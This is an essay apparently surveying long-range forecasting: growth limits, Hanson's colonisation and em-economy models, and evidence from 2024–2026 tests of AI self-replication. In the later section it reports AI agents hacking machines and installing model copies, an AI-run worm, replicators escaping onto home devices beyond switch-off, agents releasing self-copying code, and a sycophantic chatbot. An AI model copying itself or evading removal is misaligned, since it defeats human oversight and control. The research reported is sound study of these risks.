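Taken at face value, the growth record suggests that growth will speed up between about 2030 and 2120, after which the economy would double in anywhere from days to a few years. These figures are rough, but they are some evidence against a forecast that assumes steady growth for centuries.

Records of past economic growth contain almost nothing about who or what would be alive after the next transition. World output is the market value of goods and services, and the same kind of curve can describe an economy of hunters, factory workers or software. The meaning of output could also change. Roodman suggests that if AI is doing the economic modelling a century from now, it may count the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber humans. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and Hanson's method might have predicted faster growth, but could not have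 learned from output figures that rich people would choose to have small families.

The speed-up would also end long before 2300. Hanson calculates that even a slow new mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would last only forty years. Still faster modes might follow, but he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. To describe 2300, a forecaster who accepts his argument has to work out what those limits allow.

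## Reasoning from competition and physical limits to the far future

A few writers think we can work out roughly where civilisation is going by reasoning from competition and physical limits. If they are right, a forecaster may be able to say more about the distant future than about the next century, just as someone who knows where Bostrom's traveller is going can locate her more easily after five hours than after one.

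### Why present growth has to end

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. It would then double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and 8,200 years is too short to reach other galaxies, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would match the sun's whole output in about 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500.

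The speed of light tightens this limit further. If people or machines spread outward from Earth at that speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of the time since they left. After about 150 years, that volume grows by less than 2 per cent a year. From then on, 2 per cent growth requires them to get more value from each cubic light-year every year.

Some of Karnofsky's readers saw no problem with that, because people might come to value their experiences more and more without using more matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach even that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150,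 but he uses ten times too many seconds in a year.) He admits that the example does not prove continued growth impossible.

The argument from physical limits applies equally to people and software, but it hardly constrains a forecast for 2300 unless growth speeds up. At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would be 227 times as large by then, which breaks no physical law. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the physical limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within about 20.

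### A race between the stars

Robin Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), tries to describe some of our descendants in a million years. He thinks nobody can forecast technology through even a few more doublings of the economy, because innovations are so hard to anticipate. To forecast further ahead, he says, one has to assume that technology will by then have reached limits "even we can now foresee". This assumption avoids Popper's objection, because once technology has stopped improving, there are no more discoveries to predict. But the approach works only if people in the 2020s have identified the right limits.

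Hanson considers colonists at the edge of a region spreading out from Earth. His main assumptions are:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens are close enough to interfere.
- Technology barely improves any more, and almost everyone has access to it.
- Useful resources lie in scattered "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing between them.
- A colony can send out "seeds", each able to build a new colony, but seeds fail more often on longer journeys.
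- Defending an oasis costs much less than conquering one.
- Colonists differ in their goals, pass those goals on, and are not all under one authority.

A central authority near Earth could punish early colonists by sending richer and better-equipped expeditions after them. Hanson thinks it would lose this power once growth and innovation slowed, because nobody could then catch up with colonists who had a long lead.

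His earlier paper contains the mathematics. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks how long a colony should grow before it sends out seeds. If it launches early, it can afford only a few. If it waits, it can afford more, but other colonists may get ahead. Suppose the colony has resources R after s years, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive a journey of length x. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

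G = R/(C × A).

If seeds travel at speed v, each generation takes s + x/v years, ignoring the time needed to stop. The frontier therefore advances at a speed of

x/(s + x/v).

Colonists at the frontier have to make this speed as high as possible while keeping G at 1 or more, so that their line does not die out. If G were above 1, colonists who launched a little sooner or aimed a little further would pull ahead. So at the frontier G equals 1, which means that on average only one seed from each colony survives, however many it launches. Hanson points out that the same is true of wild plants.

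Suppose, for illustration, that seeds travel at a tenth of the speed of light and half of them fail every ten light-years. The colony would grow quickly for 300 years and slowly after that.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light-years travelled | Years per generation | Frontier speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 20 | 300 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 64 | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |
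| 300 | 1,024 | 100 | 1,300 | 7.7% |
| 400 | 2,048 | 110 | 1,500 | 7.3% |

The best time to launch is after 300 years, just as growth slows. Hanson proves a general version of this result for seeds that fail at a constant rate per light-year. He also finds that tough seeds are extremely valuable. In this example, if seeds failed half as often, only 32 would have to set out for one to survive the 100 light-years, so each would be worth 32 ordinary ones.

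Hanson calls life at the frontier "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. Colonists there devote almost no resources to anything that doesn't help them grow or travel, and they neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. He suggests they would regard this life as normal, and might find it noble and even happy.

### Behind the frontier

How much luxury slows a colonist depends on the details. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a contest between "Locusts", who want only to expand, and "Eudaimonians", who also want to fill the stars with happy lives, and discusses how big an advantage the Locusts would have. With the figures above, the advantage would be small. A colony that used half its resources for happiness could launch 512 seeds instead of 1,024. The seeds could travel 90 light-years instead of 100, and the colony's line would advance at 7.5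 per cent of light speed instead of 7.7. By the time the Locusts had gone 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, the Eudaimonians would be about 2,500 light-years behind.

That is still enough to exclude them from the frontier, but the frontier is a small part of the colonised region. In 1998 Hanson expected the rest to be mostly deserted. He compared the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, with few stragglers behind it. By 2008 he had noticed that the result changes completely if a few colonists settle down, because they could fill the empty region and defend it. Competition selects only weakly against leaving some people behind. The settlers' traits would depend on whatever habits their frontier ancestors happened to have, which Hanson calls "somewhat arbitrary".

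This limitation is serious because most of the colonised volume would eventually be far behind the frontier. Wei Dai had asked on an email list in March 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

Selection also needs many generations, and there might be only a few. According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Hanson's result depends on short journeys, which give competition many generations to act. If colonists could cross enormous distances in one trip, their original goals might survive. Hanson rules this out by assuming that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage.

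Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. Even with such low percentages, this is a fairly bold claim for a forecast that far ahead, and there is little evidence to check it against. The 1998 paper suggested that alien colonists might already have passed our solar system and left it alone, in which case astronomers might one day see a distant wall of activity where the frontier is now. Hanson's later view that settlers would fill the region behind the frontier makes this harder to believe, since we see no settlers.

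None of this describes the world in 2300, because a seed that left Earth today at a tenth of the speed of light would have travelled about 27 light-years by then, and competition between colonies would barely have begun.

### One new technology and ordinary economics

Hanson used a different method for a nearer future. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people learn to scan human brains and run them cheaply on computers before anyone works out how to build human-level AI from scratch. He applies standard results from economics and other fields to a world with these emulated brains, or "ems". Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, quotes Hanson's rules for choosing between outcomes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson chooses the most likely outcome when one looks clearly more likely than the others, and usually the one that is easiest to analyse when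 several look about equally likely.

Sandberg explains that Hanson chose ems because nobody can say much about minds that engineers design from scratch. Ems would start out with human abilities and psychology, which we already know a good deal about.

Hanson's most important conclusion is that competition would push ems' wages down to subsistence. Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If Google has a thousand positions for programmers, it can pay for one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times instead of finding a thousand people. Other companies can do the same, so the supply of programmers grows as long as an extra copy earns more than it costs to run. Competition among the copies lowers pay until it roughly equals the cost of the computer time. If a year of computer time costs $100, an em will earn about $100 a year. Humans have often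 lived near subsistence too, but they take about twenty years to raise another worker, while copying an em could take minutes.

Many of the book's stranger details follow from similar arithmetic. An em with only $10 in savings could retire by running a thousand times more slowly, which would cost 10 cents a year. A 1 per cent return would pay for that indefinitely, although she would experience only a week every twenty years.

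Some reviewers thought the wage forecast too pessimistic. In *Age of Em Criticism*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that the economist Peter St Onge could not see the value of human-like labour falling as low as the cost of running an em, however many workers there were. Neerav Kingsland suggested that ems might develop a taboo against copying themselves. Hanson replied that taboos against having children did not keep wages up for most of pre-industrial history. This answers Kingsland well unless the taboo is enforced everywhere, since a single group that ignored it could supply all the workers anyone wanted.

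St Onge's objection needs a different answer. If computers are scarce, ems will bid up the price of computer time until it matches what they can earn. Their work could then remain valuable while most of the money went to the computers' owners. It is therefore safer to predict that wages will be close to running costs than that they will be low in dollars.

Hanson also expects this economy to double about once a month. One of his arguments is that factories today can make machines worth as much as their own in one to three months. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow this growth, including zoning laws, scarce materials and any essential job that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems doubled the present growth rate of the world economy. Caplan is probably right that the time factories need to reproduce their machines shows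 only how fast the economy could grow without such bottlenecks. The wage argument doesn't depend on monthly doubling, but it does require enough computers for ems to compete with one another.

### Selection without organisms

Ems would at least begin as copies of people. In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson looks further ahead, to a time when people have either moved their minds out of biological bodies or replaced them with new designs. He says natural selection as Earth has known it would then basically end.

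Hanson expects competing firms to make future objects, combining design elements from many sources and paying for most of those elements. Unlike bacteria, which find their own energy and build their own copies, these objects would depend on one another for parts and power, much as a phone depends on chip factories and electricity grids. Selection would continue because customers and investors would still favour some designs over others.

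This is compatible with the frontier model, in which a seed has to survive alone, because a seed carries enough equipment to start a whole local economy. That economy would be largely self-sufficient even if no single part of it was.

The post contains few predictions, partly because Hanson thinks the theory he needs doesn't exist yet. Lewontin's conditions still apply if successful designs resemble their successors, but it is hard to say what counts as a parent when a product combines parts from fifty suppliers. Hanson asks biologists who are good at abstraction to help. One reader adds that accidents of history can last a very long time, and that our distant descendants may still turn screws to the right to tighten them. Competition removes habits that put their followers at a disadvantage, so it has little effect on neutral conventions like this one.

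### How much uncertainty a chain can carry

If a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it falls to 11 per cent. Sandberg notes that critics of scenarios worry that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Alexander was struck by such detail in *The Age of Em*, which spends two pages on the swear words ems might use.

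Hanson accepts the arithmetic and, in passages that Sandberg quotes, puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall. If the book is useless without those assumptions, these figures imply a chance of about one in three that they hold. It is unclear how anyone would test the 30 and 10 per cent estimates, because "usefully inform" is too vague to measure with a Brier score.

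His better reply is that his predictions don't all depend on one another. If he is wrong about swear words, his argument about wages is unaffected. He told Caplan that most of the book's predictions would survive Caplan's main criticisms, and challenged him to check five pages chosen at random. The claim on the first of these pages was that an em economy would replace inefficient arrangements more quickly than ours does, and Caplan called it reasonable in a later post for Econlib. But nearly every prediction in the book depends on ems arriving first, so an error there would affect almost all of them.

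### AI arrived without emulation

Hanson expected ems in roughly a century and human-level AI much later. According to Alexander, Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At a constant pace, that means 200 to 400 years in total. Surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, but Hanson put less weight on them.

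Alexander objected that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists the same question about brain emulation. He also pointed out that engineers usually build their own design before anyone can copy the biological version. They made cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. In 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few hundred neurons.

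Alexander has been right about the order so far. Companies now sell AI systems that write software and answer questions in ordinary language, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The investor Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), also wrote that one of the book's most uncertain assumptions was that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. In an excerpt in Overcoming Bias' *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, he still thought the scenario was worth studying even if its probability was well under 50 per cent.

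Part of the book can still be right despite this mistake. Sandberg argues that cheap copies of skilled labour would transform the economy whether they came from brain scans or from designed AI. If several companies sell software that does the same job, competition should push its price towards the cost of running it, as it does with ems. Humans doing that job would then have to compete with that price. But the predictions about how ems would live depend on human psychology, so there is much less reason to apply them to AI systems that did not begin as people.

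### Which traits would win

Even if ems had come first, it would be hard to predict which kind competition would favour. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He concludes that much of the detail Hanson infers from how ordinary people behave is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Alexander goes further and expects employers to alter ems with simulated stimulants, and perhaps control their sense of reward, until they would not fall in love at all.

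In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would more often repurpose them than remove them. For example, breaks make people more productive. People whose minds wander may notice problems they would miss if they stayed focused, and workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. But Hanson defends this claim only for the early years of an em economy and offers no long-term assurances.

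Hanson makes a stronger claim for competition itself in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, an interview with Wright, where he calls it one of the most robust things we can use to predict strange worlds. He also says that the space of possible minds is enormous, and that people a thousand years ago would have found the industrial revolution hard to foresee. Together, these statements suggest that competition is more useful for predicting physical behaviour than character. A forecaster can calculate which strategy is fastest at the frontier, where success means speed, but success in an office might mean obedience, imagination or a talent for politics.

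Hanson expects most humans to retire comfortably on their investments while ems do the work. Caplan points out that very fast ems could live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance that it would happen within a hundred generations would be about 40 per cent. Caplan doesn't expect this, because he thinks selection for docility would make ems harmless. If he is wrong about that but his figures are right, humans' retirement might last only a year or two.

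## How close software is to copying and evolving without people

*The Age of Em* describes an economy in which the workers are software and are routinely copied. In 2026, people still do most of the copying of AI systems and nearly all of the choosing between them. Whether software will soon manage without people involves four questions: whether it can copy itself, whether the copies will vary, whether selection among them can happen without people, and whether it can keep itself powered. Software could do some of these without the others, such as evolving freely while still relying on people for electricity.

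| Test | What would show that software has passed it |
|---|---|
| Copying without help | A program keeps making working copies of itself for months, on computers whose owners want it gone, with nobody steering it |
| Heritable variation | Copies differ in ways that affect how often they copy, and their own copies inherit the difference, with no programmer making the change |
| Selection not directed by people | Variants that spread faster become more common over many generations, although nobody chose them |
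| Independence | Computers and power plants keep running, and grow in number, after people stop working on them |

Software could pass all four without bringing about the transition. Bacteria pass the biological equivalents and don't run the world.

### Copying without help

Ordinary computer worms have long been able to copy themselves without people, spreading between computers without anyone opening a file. In January 2003, the Slammer worm at first doubled in number about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 computers it could infect. It soon ran out of new computers to infect because it could enter only those with one particular flaw.

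An AI system might do better because it can work out what to do on an unfamiliar machine. But it also has much more to copy. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a copy is useless until it is running with software that lets it act.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models that anyone can download had copied themselves. When told to start a separate working copy of itself, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The group later tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could do it. Critics correctly replied that the models had done little more than copy some files and start a program, with nobody trying to stop them. Ten trials per model is also a small sample.

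The British government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a wider range of skills. The institute's benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 20 evaluations, with tasks such as buying computing power and keeping access to a machine. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The tests used simplified versions of the real tasks in controlled settings. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of installing themselves on a machine and staying there.

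RepliBench is more useful for ruling replication out than for demonstrating it. The AI Security Institute says a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all could complete the whole sequence. If a model succeeded at each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, independently, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

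Several groups tested the whole sequence of copying steps in 2026. Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, put AI agents on an isolated network and told them to break into another computer and set up a copy there. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 81 per cent. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen, Alibaba's downloadable model, rather than a copy of itself.

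Palisade had also planted the weaknesses for the agents to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The size of each copy will matter less if small models become capable enough.

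Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype worm, built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs its AI model on the computers it has infected. According to Clark, the worm found a weakness in about 80 per cent of cases, exploited it in 53 per cent of those, and copied itself after 88 per cent of successful exploits, using ready-made tools for the copying. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37 per cent, or an average of one copy for about every three such computers it tries.

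On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman at Anthropic published the most recent results, which focus on cheap household devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), a small model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried, which no ordinary worm could do. But The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models struggled to complete the whole replication sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger downloadable model, completed it on an isolated network of eight simulated devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials.

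Zhou and Freeman left these devices unprotected, and call the result an upper limit on what would happen in reality. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication. He is right in the narrow sense, because the small model that spread did not direct the spreading, and GLM-5.2 stayed on its server.

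Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call the estimate rough, but anyone will be able to check it within months.

It is less clear whether an AI system would try to copy itself unasked. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025, and Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), suggests that current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a 2026 test in which Claude agents with competing objectives released self-copying code against one another, though releasing such code is different from copying themselves.

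Software doesn't need a motive to spread, and the Slammer worm had none. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals deliberately using self-replicating AI agents, but a criminal who released one and lost control of it would have started a replicator just as effectively. AI systems can copy models in test conditions, but nobody has shown one sustaining itself against owners trying to remove it.

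### Variation that copies inherit

The Slammer worm copied itself extremely fast but hardly evolved. It was less than 400 bytes long, and a random change would usually have broken it. Some viruses scramble their code with every copy to hide from scanners, but programmers design the scrambling, and it doesn't change what the virus does. When a worm improves, it is usually because a person rewrote it.

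Researchers have built artificial worlds in which copying errors do produce new kinds of programs. In the best known, Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program and released it into a simulated computer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the copies competed for processor time and memory while mutations changed them. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. Without further programming by Ray, parasites of only 45 instructions soon evolved, which were shorter because they used their neighbours' copying code, followed by hosts that could resist them.

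But he had written the first replicator himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a very simple programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, so most of a typical program did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and nothing rewarded them for copying.

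Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Mutation wasn't necessary, since takeovers were about as common without it. A lucky start doesn't usually explain them either, because only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 epochs. When the team planted a single hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. Other programs can easily overwrite a lone replicator before it spreads.

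Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. A follow-up from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. It introduced a way to detect the first replicator directly, instead of waiting for a takeover. In the soup of interacting programs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs completely at random took 29 million, but random programs with a better mixture of instructions took only 94,000, about 53 times fewer than the soup. (The paper reports 25 times, apparently because it compares programs with interactions, each of which yields two programs.) Interaction is therefore not an especially good way of finding a replicator, though programs still have to interact for one to spread.

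Evolution continued after the takeovers, but not very far. In one experiment, the programs ran on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The first replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way, a few bytes at a time. Several variants often coexisted until natural selection produced better copiers, which used the chip's built-in command for copying whole blocks of memory and took over. *Computational Life* describes no program that did much besides copy itself and compete for space. The program that reads and carries out the instructions also stayed fixed, as *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes.

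The team saw no replicators arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest one they could write in it was 60 bytes long. Even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, none arose in billions of executions, although replicators spread readily when the team planted them. Length probably isn't the only obstacle, but these results suggest that a self-copying language model, which takes up gigabytes, is unlikely to emerge from random code, so people would have to supply the first one, as Ray did.

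Its descendants might then vary in a way that Ray's programs could not. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that AI agents in Zhou and Freeman's study raised their success rate at installing a model from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when they received debugging notes from earlier generations. The notes are heritable and affect how often copying succeeds, so they come close to meeting the variation test. They are more like culture than genes, since the weights stay the same. The experiment does not show that such notes would keep improving over hundreds of generations, and they might accumulate errors instead.

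AI companies produce much larger variations whenever they train a new model, and AI now does part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the published research in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of it fifteen months later. But writing most of the code is different from deciding what to train. To pass the variation test, AI systems would have to produce successors that differ in useful ways without people specifying, checking or approving the changes.

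### Selection that nobody directs

In Tierra and the Google experiments, nobody scored the programs, and those that copied themselves most successfully became more common. In Avida, a system similar to Tierra, researchers reward programs with extra running time for carrying out calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski et al., 2003) found that the hardest calculation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only the hardest did. So far, undirected selection has made software better at copying itself, but more useful skills have evolved only when researchers chose what to reward.

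People direct nearly all selection among commercial AI systems. A developer trains many versions of a model, compares their test results, safety and cost, releases a few, and withdraws old ones when they are no longer worth running. Users influence the outcome by paying for one model rather than another and by rating answers, and developers can use those ratings in training. If a model is downloadable, its maker can't withdraw it, and people modify it in thousands of ways. People soon forget most of these versions because nobody finds them useful.

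This kind of selection can favour traits that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and found that the updated model flattered people excessively, partly because the company had trained it on users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o, but so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from its chatbot in February 2026. The model's appeal to users kept it available for about six more months, but people made each of these decisions, as those who compare AI to domesticated animals would expect.

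If a replicator got loose on badly secured devices, owners and security firms would delete the copies they noticed, and the ones they missed would keep multiplying. People would affect which variants survived, but nobody would be choosing them. Zhou and Freeman warn that such a replicator would have no central point at which to switch it off. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them as expecting a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control.

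Software that copies itself might still evolve slowly. At one generation a week, a new variant with a 1 per cent advantage per generation would take about 26 years to grow from one in a million to half the population. With a 10 per cent advantage, it would take less than three years. To show that software was evolving without human help, researchers would have to collect copies in the wild over time, find that the common variants spread faster than their ancestors, and establish that nobody had released an improved version. Researchers have done the equivalent for bacteria many times, but not for AI.

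### Power, chips and television boxes

Software is furthest from passing the test of independence. People run the chip factories and power stations, supply them with materials, fuel and parts from many countries, and maintain the cooling systems and network cables. AI helps design chips and manage electricity grids, but it can't yet replace the technicians and miners.

Software depends on people to make chips, and if they stopped, it would lose its hardware gradually. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years and 99 per cent in about 44. Software would have at most those 44 years to become able to run the whole chip supply chain, and it would need electricity throughout.

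Software that escaped from data centres into people's homes would have limited computing power and would still depend on people. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 cheap Android television boxes, where it ran at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes at that speed. Criminals have already hijacked about two million such devices in a single network, enough to run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 says the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, as much as about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, although the measured speed implies only about 52,000. By either figure, the whole network would match only a few dozen of these chips. People would also still have to buy the boxes, plug them in and pay for the electricity.

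An AI system could also rent computers and pay people to look after them. RepliBench tests some of the skills this would take. The system would still depend on its suppliers, who could refuse to deal with it, but they might have little reason to if it paid on time and they didn't know it was an AI. A large company similarly depends on thousands of workers, few of whom have much say over what it does.

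For this reason, the transition could come before software passes the fourth test. If people kept the factories running while leaving more and more decisions to AI, as Hendrycks expects, software might come to determine the world's future while still depending on human labour. As long as it depended on that labour, people would be physically able to stop it, but they might not agree to do so.

Software's full independence from people would be easy to notice. One sign would be a chain of mines, factories and power plants that ran for several years without staff and made computing equipment faster than it wore out. An earlier sign would be a factory where robots built most of the machines for the next factory.

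### What the dated forecasts predict

The best-known AI forecasts give dates for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or the automation of particular jobs, not for the transition itself. Their definitions of these events also differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The experts' two figures together imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 per cent chance that it arrives before 2100.

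Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates for easier AI milestones. In late July 2026, it forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The earlier milestone requires one system to do well on a conversation test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, a school maths exam and an old video game. The later one requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

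The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, focuses on AI research. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI system that can do the work of the best human programmers in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The group has since revised its dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

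A superhuman coder would contribute most to heritable variation, because it could do much of the work of designing its successors. It would not need to copy itself without permission, and people could still choose which successors to keep. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, where software depends most on people. Metaculus's model car task requires some skill with objects, but a machine that can assemble a kit is still far from being able to build a chip factory. Only Zhou and Freeman's estimate for the end of 2026 directly addresses any of the four tests, and it covers only copying.

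If the transition requires AGI, the expert panel's figures still give a rough upper limit on its chance. An 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 corresponds to a constant chance of about 2.2 per cent a year from 2026, so the transition's average yearly chance can be no higher than that. If only half the worlds that reached AGI went on to a transition by 2100, the yearly chance would be about 0.7 per cent. A forecast for 2300 that assumes no transition has a weight of about 0.2 per cent at the higher rate and about 15 per cent at the lower one. The weight therefore depends heavily on what happens between the arrival of AGI and the transition, which none of these forecasters was asked about.

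## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The experts who expect AGI around 2050 won't know for decades whether they were right. But the dates of many older forecasts have passed, so people can check them against what happened. Few have done so carefully, and their results range from forecasters who got 3 per cent of their predictions right to one who got all of them right. The results vary partly because the forecasters were predicting different things.

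### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasters wrote too vaguely for anyone to say later whether they were right. Others gave no date, and Butler and Bernal rarely gave one. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the information is secret or if an agency no longer measures the quantity reliably.

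Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and without that nobody can calculate a Brier score. There is usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with either, so it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. For example, someone who lists fifty countries that won't have nuclear weapons in 2050 will probably be right about nearly all of them. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, and that very few studies could show why some did better than others.

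### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best test of long-range forecasts began as a side project in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. In the 1980s and 1990s, Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts, mostly about the next one to five years. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. Tetlock also asked a few of the experts to forecast 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored those forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

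Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each year's group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away or a border between countries would move. Fifteen of the forecasters counted as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders, based on their own descriptions of their work.

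Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second gives every country the same probability of change, equal to the rate at which change actually occurred, which was 12 per cent for nuclear weapons over 25 years. The second rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that rate beforehand. The table gives Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

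| Subject | Years ahead | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

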